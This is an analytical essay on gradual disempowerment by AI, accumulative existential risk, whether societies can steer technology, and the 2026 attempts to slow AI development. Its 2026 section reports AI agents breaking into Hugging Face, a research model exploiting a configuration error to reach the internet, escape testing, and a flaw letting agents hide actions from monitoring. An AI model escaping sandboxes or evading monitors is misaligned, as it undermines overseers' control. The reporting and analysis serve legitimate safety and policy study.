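Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, and these systems need people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important, though easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people. If AI did most of the work, these systems would need people less, and people would also find it harder to steer them,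 since a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example from the economy. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas provide it mostly to earn a living, and customers can buy it mostly because they have jobs too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers may have no other tasks to move to if AI can do nearly all mental work.

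They expect several pressures to speed up the replacement. A company can copy a trained AI system cheaply, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers must also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that do not apply to software. There is also a positive feedback, because fewer students will train for a profession if they expect machines to take it over, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

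Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In an invented example of how the first could lead to the second, people's total income stays at 95 units a year, while the spending that AI systems direct to their own operations starts at 5 units a year and grows by 10% annually.

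| Year | People's income | Spending on AI operations | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 95 | 34 | 74% |
| 40 | 95 | 226 | 30% |
| 60 | 95 | 1,522 | 6% |

People can still buy as many factory-made goods as before if prices stay the same. But the supply of land is fixed, so if people and AI systems all spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, people will end up with only 6% of it.

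People who already owned land would profit from its rising price, as long as the law protected their property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would keep people in power. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. However, many aristocrats stayed rich, so the comparison is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

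People could be at risk even while wages were rising. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow as machines take over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task.

### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on how ideas spread. A recipe or a way of settling disputes tends to spread if it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideologies spread too, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, an idea could spread without helping anyone, and could survive even if its human followers did not.

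Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce the same character in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues say Sydney did little harm. It is only a partial example of culture spreading without people, because it became famous through users' posts and journalists' articles.

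*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, but its source is a 2014 essay. In a large experiment around the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised they were. Three months may be too short to detect a cultural change, but the claim needs better evidence than an essay.

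States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave governments reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. This dependence also limits what rulers can do, since soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. With AI, a government could raise revenue from automated companies and use machines to watch and control the population, which might let it stop protests before they begin.

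The closest existing comparison is a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are well off by world standards even though they cannot vote their rulers out. These two countries show that a government can be generous to people who have little power over it.

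Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy long before oil companies made a major discovery there in 1969. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income if people build them first. Norway is only a partial test, since it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

### Checks, balances and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society will not necessarily correct an unhealthy one, because influence can run in either direction. Governments regulate companies, for example, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

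They add that solving a problem in one place may create another elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Instead of relying on wages, people would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

The remedies they propose fall into four groups:

- **Measuring the problem.** Researchers could track AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.
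- **Limiting AI's influence.** Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax the revenue that AI generates.
- **Strengthening human influence.** Countries could make democratic procedures faster and more representative, and people could use AI delegates to argue for their interests.
- **Aligning whole societies.** Researchers would need to work out how institutions that combine people and AI systems could keep serving people.

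Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. This is a multipolar trap, so the limits would require international agreement. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but that people can still intervene. The fourth group of remedies is a research programme rather than a policy.

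*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to adopt it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. If its argument is right, acting early makes sense. But the tax would also make governments depend on AI for income, which is the danger in the comparison with oil states. Paying the money into a fund for citizens might help, though politicians could still interfere. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half.

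*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also predicts that much of the work will come after the technology has spread, in managing its use and making sure that people who lose their jobs can meet basic needs. A developer's safety tests would do little about this, because they check how a model behaves rather than how income is distributed.

### If the technosphere no longer needed people

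Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Haff, but their premise closely resembles his rule of provision, which says that a system must give its parts what they need to do their work. The rule does not require those parts to be human. A technosphere that runs on human labour has to supply most people with food and medicine, but one that ran on machines could satisfy the rule by supplying electricity, chips and spare parts, even if people starved.

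Replacing people with machines would also remove a limit on growth. In Haff's account, if side effects such as pollution leave people unable to do their jobs, the technosphere loses its coherence. This would be terrible for people, but it would also stop the activity harming them. If machines did the work, production could continue to harm people without slowing down.

Even under the present arrangement, the rule requires only that enough people be fit to work, not that they live well. Sugar planters in the Caribbean depended on enslaved workers, yet they worked many of them to death and bought others to replace them.

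People can also be well cared for without being useful. Many families and governments support people who will never be able to work, out of affection or because voters think it right. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those families and voters are still needed themselves. There has not yet been a country where hardly anyone was needed, so what would happen in one is unknown.

Partial automation would also leave some people with power. If machines could do everything except repair transformers, the repair crews could still halt the economy by striking. The rule of provision would protect them but not necessarily anyone else, because a technosphere that needed only 10 million technicians would have to feed only them.

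### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy may keep growing while people lose their influence over it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead describes a gradual process that ends in collapse. She distinguishes "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

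This could happen even if the disruptions didn't get worse. Suppose AI causes 10 units of damage every year, and each year society repairs half of the damage left from earlier years. Unrepaired damage then levels off at 20 units. If weakened institutions can repair only a tenth of the remaining damage each year, it levels off at 100. A shock that society could once have absorbed might then be too much for it.

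Kasirzadeh's own illustration is a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040 in this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Attackers can take over large numbers of internet-connected household devices, such as refrigerators.

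Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause financial markets to crash, and riots break out. Disinformation has left people too divided to restore order, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI weapons.

The scenario explains well how problems that specialists usually study separately could make one another worse. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should stop treating social harms from AI, such as surveillance, as separate from existential risk. She also proposes a network of oversight bodies that would share data about different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. These bodies would need thresholds for how much damage is too much, which she leaves to later work.

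She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but not that its effects last forever, since world output recovered to its earlier level in 2021. The scenario gives reasons to fear a global catastrophe, but little reason to think survivors could never rebuild.

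### Jedlička on resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks both gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. People who lose their jobs may strike or vote for new laws. The Luddites, for example, broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

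He also points out that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could change politics before such AI exists. Jedlička calls such a political break a "social singularity" if it is powerful enough to redirect how people develop or use AI. It might prevent the outcome people feared.

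He doesn't expect this to be peaceful. People whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced could form separate political blocs, and the two might fight. He also doesn't expect the same result everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways. These differences are a good reason to doubt that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way and at the same time, though countries that compete may still become more alike.

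The scenarios include some negative feedback, so Jedlička's criticism goes too far when it treats them as having none. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, and temporary recoveries along the way. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, and in Critch's scenario people ask governments to close the production web. But this resistance mostly fails, and none of the accounts examines at length when it might succeed, so Jedlička is right that this point needs more argument.

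His historical examples do not settle the question either. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 was more successful, lasting 148 days and winning limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios gave in because they still needed writers. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, the same strike might achieve nothing.

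Resistance could therefore work early and fail later. Suppose that each year, for every percentage point of influence people have already lost, they lose another 0.05 points and win back 0.08 points multiplied by the share of influence they still have. With 20% lost, they would lose 1 more point that year and win back about 1.3 (20 × 0.08 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but they show how the result can depend on timing.

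| Influence already lost | Further loss per year | Won back per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 points | 1.3 points | People regain influence |
| 37.5% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points | No change |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | People lose influence |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points | People lose influence quickly |

Jedlička's reaction is strong enough to reverse the process below 37.5%, but above that threshold the process described by Kulveit and colleagues takes over. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, or whether there is one. Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order.

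Even a large loss of influence need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. People whose government lets AI draft its laws do not meet this definition if they can still vote the government out and it can still stop using the AI. Applying the definition to a scenario means asking at each stage who could still reverse the change and what they would have to give up to do it.

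### Evidence from conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how individuals hand over their own judgement. The study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill does not count unless it has one of these effects, so a sailor who uses satellite navigation instead of the stars is not disempowered. Since the researchers usually could not see what users did after a conversation, they mainly rated its potential to cause such effects.

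Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. A few, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted it.

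Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Developers use such ratings to train their models, so they could reward the behaviour without meaning to. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the change may partly reflect which users chose to send feedback.

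The study supports a small part of the argument about culture by showing that some people let AI make personal decisions for them and often like the result at the time. It does not test whether governments and companies neglect people they no longer need. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone even though their work reflects human values less well. To test that, researchers would have to compare what the two groups produce, not just study what people say to a chatbot.

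## Can people steer the technosphere?

Donges, Lucht and colleagues, who study the climate, living things and human societies as one connected system, give the most direct reply to Haff. In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), they call his view of human agency extreme and see "at best mixed evidence" that technology follows its own course whatever people intend. They accept that lock-in is real, since the owners of a coal plant want to recover what they spent on it, but they see no reason to assume in advance that people cannot change course. They cite the worldwide ban on CFCs and Germany's exit from nuclear power as examples of governments opting out of a large technology.

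### Macro-agency

Donges and colleagues place collective bodies, such as governments and charities, between the individual and the technosphere, a step that Haff's rules mostly leave out. Individuals influence these bodies, which direct power grids, food systems and other large technologies. They call the bodies' capacity to do this macro-agency. A single German voter, for instance, could not switch off a reactor, but voters could change the parliament, which could change the law under which the reactor ran.

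Either step can fail. A government may ignore its voters, or a utility may persuade the government to drop a law. Donges and colleagues also acknowledge that collective bodies must work within their own rules and past decisions.

Donges and colleagues think technology and society influence each other and evolve together. A city with wide roads and few trains gives people a reason to buy cars, and people with cars vote for more roads. But they can also vote for a tram line, which gives newcomers a reason to do without a car. The researchers propose simulating this with networks of people, institutions and machines whose connections change over time. Such a model might show where a small group could set off a large change, but the researchers had not built one, and they warn that it would need an enormous amount of data.

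They also object that Haff leaves out people's ability to think about their situation and act differently. If officials came to believe that nobody could steer technology, they might stop trying, and the resulting lack of control would seem to confirm their belief. A warning can also turn out wrong because it prompts people to act, as Jedlička argues about fear of AI.

Donges and colleagues partly argue against a stronger claim than Haff's. Haff says technology is "largely" beyond human control and allows for exceptions, so mixed evidence does not refute him. But it does shift the question to how much people can steer technology, and under what conditions.

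*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who is trying to achieve what. Besides setting goals and having requisite variety, a controller needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subordinates whose goals are close enough to its own. For example, a government that bans a gas but cannot detect it has no means of achieving its goal.

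### Who directs it and who profits

Another objection is that talk of an autonomous system hides the people and firms who direct it and profit from it. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg made this argument about the word "Anthropocene" in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), and it applies equally to "technosphere". They point out that a small number of British factory owners, rather than humanity as a whole, chose the steam engine, because they could afford it and expected to gain. By 2008, the rich industrial countries had less than a fifth of the world's people but had produced about 73% of the carbon dioxide released since 1850. Hornborg adds elsewhere that people treat machines as productive in themselves and overlook the cheap labour and land that make them profitable.

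In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Malm argues that British mill owners moved from water to steam while water power was still cheaper. Steam let them build in towns, where workers were plentiful and easier to replace. If he is right, the price of energy alone does not explain the change. Competition might still explain part of it, because owners who found cheaper workers could undersell those who stayed by the river.

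Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, similarly argues that a small number of companies, militaries and governments produce most catastrophic risk. The Carbon Majors database, which traces emissions to the companies that extract the fuel or make the cement, partly supports him. It links about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2023 to 36 companies. A few dozen companies are easier to regulate than eight billion people, but most of the 36 are state-owned, so the governments that would have to restrain them also depend on their income.

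The literary scholar Bruce Clarke reaches a similar conclusion from systems theory. In *Humanizing the Technosphere* (Gaian Systems, 2019), he objects to Haff's picture of a power grid that "bristles with protective capabilities" like an animal defending itself. Theorists call a living cell operationally closed because it makes the parts and processes that keep it going. Clarke says Haff never shows that the technosphere has this property, so responsibility for its development returns to human beings.

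This is a good reason not to treat the technosphere as an agent with interests, but it doesn't show that anyone can direct the technosphere. A traffic jam isn't an agent either, and no driver in it can make it move. Identifying who profits helps explain who resists a change and who should pay for it. Whether they could change course alone depends on what happens to a company or country that tries, and the record is mixed.

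### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances, and every country eventually joined it. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty covers. Scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

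This was possible partly because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. These companies could develop and sell substitutes, so they did not have to give up the business. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch.

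Compliance was unusually easy to check because CFCs mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

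Even this success needed correcting, because many of the substitutes were HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

### Nuclear warheads

The fall in the number of nuclear warheads since the 1980s is a harder case, because governments thought they needed these weapons to survive. It had some of the same advantages as the CFC ban. The United States and Russia owned nearly all the weapons, and still own almost 90%, so the two governments could make most of the reduction themselves. A treaty they signed in 1987 let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles, and by 1991 they had eliminated 2,692.

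A smaller arsenal also substituted for a larger one, because a country that can destroy its rival with 2,000 warheads loses little security by giving up another 20,000. Russia even made money from the reduction. Between 1993 and 2013 it sold the United States uranium from the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads, and American power stations used the uranium as fuel.

These conditions explain why the reduction went so far and why it stopped where it did. No nuclear state has an easy substitute for its last few hundred warheads. Governments reversed an arms race, but they have not removed the rivalry that could start another. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and was adding about 100 a year.

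### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany shows that a government can close an established industry even if its neighbours keep theirs. Nuclear power supplied about 30% of German electricity in 2000, when the government and the utilities agreed to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. It reversed that decision the following year, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and closed eight of the country's 17 reactors. Operators shut down the last three in April 2023.

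To phase out nuclear power, the German government had to deal with only four large utilities, and anyone could see whether a reactor was running. It also paid these utilities about 2.4 billion euros in compensation, which reduced the resistance that Donges and colleagues expect from owners of existing plants. Germany was giving up a source of energy rather than a weapon, so it did not have to fear a military threat from France's reactors.

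People can steer the technosphere and still steer it badly. Germany closed nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Renewables have since grown to supply more than half of Germany's electricity, but if the country had kept its reactors, it could have closed more coal plants sooner.

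### Carbon emissions and renewable energy

In 1992 governments signed the United Nations climate convention, which committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were then about 22.5 billion tonnes a year. By 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, they had reached about 38 billion tonnes, an increase of nearly 70%. This increase is the best evidence for Haff's view, since people had a clear warning, a stated goal and more than three decades to act.

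The conditions that helped with CFCs were mostly missing for fossil fuels. Billions of people burn them, and for a long time the substitutes cost more. Governments can estimate one another's emissions fairly well from fuel sales, but no country faces a serious penalty for missing its target. Most of the harm from each country's emissions also falls on others, which creates a multipolar trap.

Likavčan expects any solution to come from changing the technosphere's energy supply, because people cannot remove carbon dioxide from the air as fast as they emit it. He gives humanity a "decisive role" in this change. But so far, renewables have added to fossil energy more than they have replaced it. In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, the sociologist Richard York (2012) examined about fifty years of data from most of the world's countries and found that each extra unit of non-fossil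 energy displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. The IEA reported that renewables met 38% of the growth in energy demand in 2024, while oil, gas and coal met 54%.

Renewables could still replace fossil fuels. If clean sources supply a share s of energy demand, and demand grows by g a year, clean supply must grow by g/s a year to meet all the new demand. With demand growing by 1.3% a year and a clean share of one-fifth, clean supply has to grow by 6.5% a year to keep fossil use level. Once the share reaches two-fifths, 3.25% is enough. A transition that eventually succeeds can therefore look like a failure early on.

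Electricity may already be passing this point. Ember, an energy research group, found that solar and wind generated about 400 terawatt-hours more in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Demand rose by about 370 terawatt-hours, and fossil generation fell by 0.3%. Much of the growth in solar and wind followed a fall of roughly 90% in the price of solar power during the 2010s. German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy contributed a good deal to that fall, so governments helped create the cheap substitute that was missing in 1992.

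| Case | Who had to change | Substitute | How outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few chemical companies | Other gases at a modest cost | Measuring the air | Almost complete phase-out |
| Nuclear warheads | Mainly two states | A smaller arsenal | Inspections and satellites | Down by more than 80%, but some arsenals are growing |
| German reactors | Four utilities | Coal, imports and renewables | Watching the plants | All closed |
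| Fossil carbon | Billions of users | Expensive until recently | Fuel sales, but with weak penalties | Up by nearly 70% since 1992 |

Haff could reply that even the successes only replaced one part of the technosphere with another. People still have refrigerators, Germans still have electricity and the nuclear states can still destroy one another. This is fair, but replacing a part can remove most of the danger, as it did with CFCs. The reply is stronger against hopes of limiting the technosphere's total use of energy or materials, which no worldwide agreement has ever done.

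### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

For much of 2026, AI companies said they wanted to slow down, and sometimes they did. Their behaviour tests whether people can restrain a technology while competition is still speeding it up.

In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this in a multipolar trap, because a promise to stop hurts a company most when a rival is close behind.

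OpenAI first paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It suspended some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters and, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. The company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

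On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements showed that the executives recognised a shared problem, but did not yet require them to give anything up.

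OpenAI made a more expensive decision about a week later, when it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*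 (2026).

OpenAI's pauses were real but short, and they came after something had gone wrong. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September but released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Anthropic's next decision is stronger evidence of restraint. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only 11 days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, so it had new investors to answer to. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and compliance work. Smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic alone will decide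 whether it has made enough progress to resume in January.

A single delay does not change the pace of development. If a model's abilities doubled every six months, a six-week pause would leave them about 15% lower at any later date than without the pause, but they would still double every six months. To slow the pace, companies would need a lasting limit that their rivals also accepted.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed defining such a limit by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for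 OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures must be on a related scale.

Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies would also have to trust one another's figures or let auditors check them. Scientists could detect cheating on CFCs by measuring the air, but they have no similar way to check a score that a company calculates on its own computers. The proposal does not include a first threshold, and no company has made a binding commitment.

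Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises laboratories on how to reduce this risk. Governments could remove the obstacle by exempting safety agreements or by setting the limits themselves. Amodei now wants federal law to require risk assessments before training, require outside audits, and let a regulator block dangerous releases. Large companies can afford such audits more easily than small ones, so his proposal may also benefit Anthropic commercially.

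### What governments have agreed

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. It might make companies' conduct easier to observe, but it does not protect a cautious company from a rival that breaks its promise.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first dialogue, held while Trump was publicly rejecting limits. A few days later the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Its aims include sharing good practice in testing models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury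 Secretary*).

In November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the American treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump said that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A channel for reporting accidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.

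AI meets one of the conditions that made the CFC ban possible, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models. But these models have no good substitute. Older models are good enough for many tasks, but not for a company or army whose rival has a newer one. Outsiders also cannot yet check what a laboratory does with its computers. The events of 2026 show that companies can pause for weeks at some cost, even when no accident has occurred. No company has yet accepted a limit that would still apply if a competitor moved ahead.

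### A mature technosphere

Some scientists think the technosphere could eventually regulate itself. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) compares the technosphere's development with that of life. Early microbes had little influence on the planet. Much later, living things helped keep conditions on Earth suitable for themselves, for example by influencing the amount of oxygen in the air. Frank and colleagues call today's technosphere immature because it changes the planet without maintaining the conditions it needs to survive. In a mature one, people would use their knowledge of the whole planet to adjust what they do so that the technosphere maintained those conditions.

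This is operational closure, the property that Clarke says Haff never demonstrates. Frank and colleagues agree that the technosphere does not have it yet, since burning fossil fuels damages the climate on which farms and cities depend. They use a ratio, γ, to compare how long a population takes to grow with how long it takes to change the climate:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is yearly emissions per person and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the birth rate without technology, and ΔT is how much warming the society can tolerate. Suppose a population of N would warm the planet by 0.03 degrees a year and could tolerate 3 degrees, and B is 0.5% a year. Then γ is 0.03 / (0.005 × 3) = 2, and dangerous warming arrives before the population has time to adjust. If people cut emissions per person by three-quarters,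 γ falls to 0.5.

In one run of this model, rising temperatures halve the population within three centuries, but the decline begins around the year 2800, so the run is an illustration rather than a forecast. The formula is most useful for showing that the result depends partly on P, which people can change.

Frank and colleagues count the response to CFCs as an early sign of maturity. They call it "nascent" because separate governments made the decisions. They don't think a mature technosphere would need a world government, since many local decisions can add up to stable behaviour overall. A technosphere run by a benevolent dictator would not count as mature, because control would be centralised.

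Agreeing on a goal could still be difficult. Suppose three countries are choosing between plans A, B and C. From best to worst, the first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so every plan would lose a vote against one of the others. Frank and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this sort while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Countries don't always disagree in this way, but humanity may not have a single set of goals to steer by.

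In *Redesign of Earth's Technosphere to Pass Through the "Great Filter"*, Turner (2023) says a transition to maturity requires people to recognise the danger, understand what to change and organise worldwide to change it. He thinks scientists have done the first two for climate change, which leaves the political work. The record since 1992 supports him, because emissions kept rising long after the science was clear.

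*Planetary Intelligence*, a review in Inference, doubts that a technosphere's maturity would last, because organisms age and die after they mature, and species disappear. But a technosphere need not age like an animal. The review also cites the lack of any sign of other civilisations, which is weak evidence about Earth's future, both here and in arguments for collapse. The reviewer is right that the idea of a mature technosphere is speculative, and describes it as a useful fiction that might inspire people to protect the planet.

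### What evidence would decide the question

Donges and colleagues name only successful cases, which can show that steering is possible but not how often it works. A fairer test would start with a complete list of attempts to restrict a technology or pollutant, including forgotten ones, and record the number of producers, the cost of substitutes and the means of checking compliance before looking at the results. Haff would be right about most of the technosphere if steering worked only where all three were already favourable, but wrong on an important point if governments often succeeded by creating those conditions themselves, as they did with cheap solar power.

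Carbon emissions are another test. A fall of 2% or 3% a year for a decade, without a long recession, would show that people can move the technosphere away from its largest source of energy. If clean energy became cheaper than fossil fuels for nearly every use and emissions still did not fall over the next twenty years, that would be strong evidence for Haff's view.

The best evidence that people can steer AI would be a company or country obeying a limit that outsiders could verify, even when breaking the limit would let it catch up with a rival. Short pauses by the leading companies cannot provide this evidence, because a company with a lead gives up much less by waiting.

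## Is advanced AI a new danger or more of the same?

The race among AI companies in 2026 resembled earlier races over coal and warships, with each side afraid to be the first to stop. Some writers go further and say markets and corporations already behave like the misaligned AI systems people fear. If so, advanced AI would extend an old danger, and whatever restrained the technosphere would restrain AI too. Others think a machine able to plan for itself would be dangerous in ways that no company has been.

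### Corporations compared with AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang writes that technology companies already pursue growth in much the same way. He uses "insight" to mean the ability to step back and ask whether a plan is a good idea. People have this ability, but he argues that markets don't reward managers for using it.

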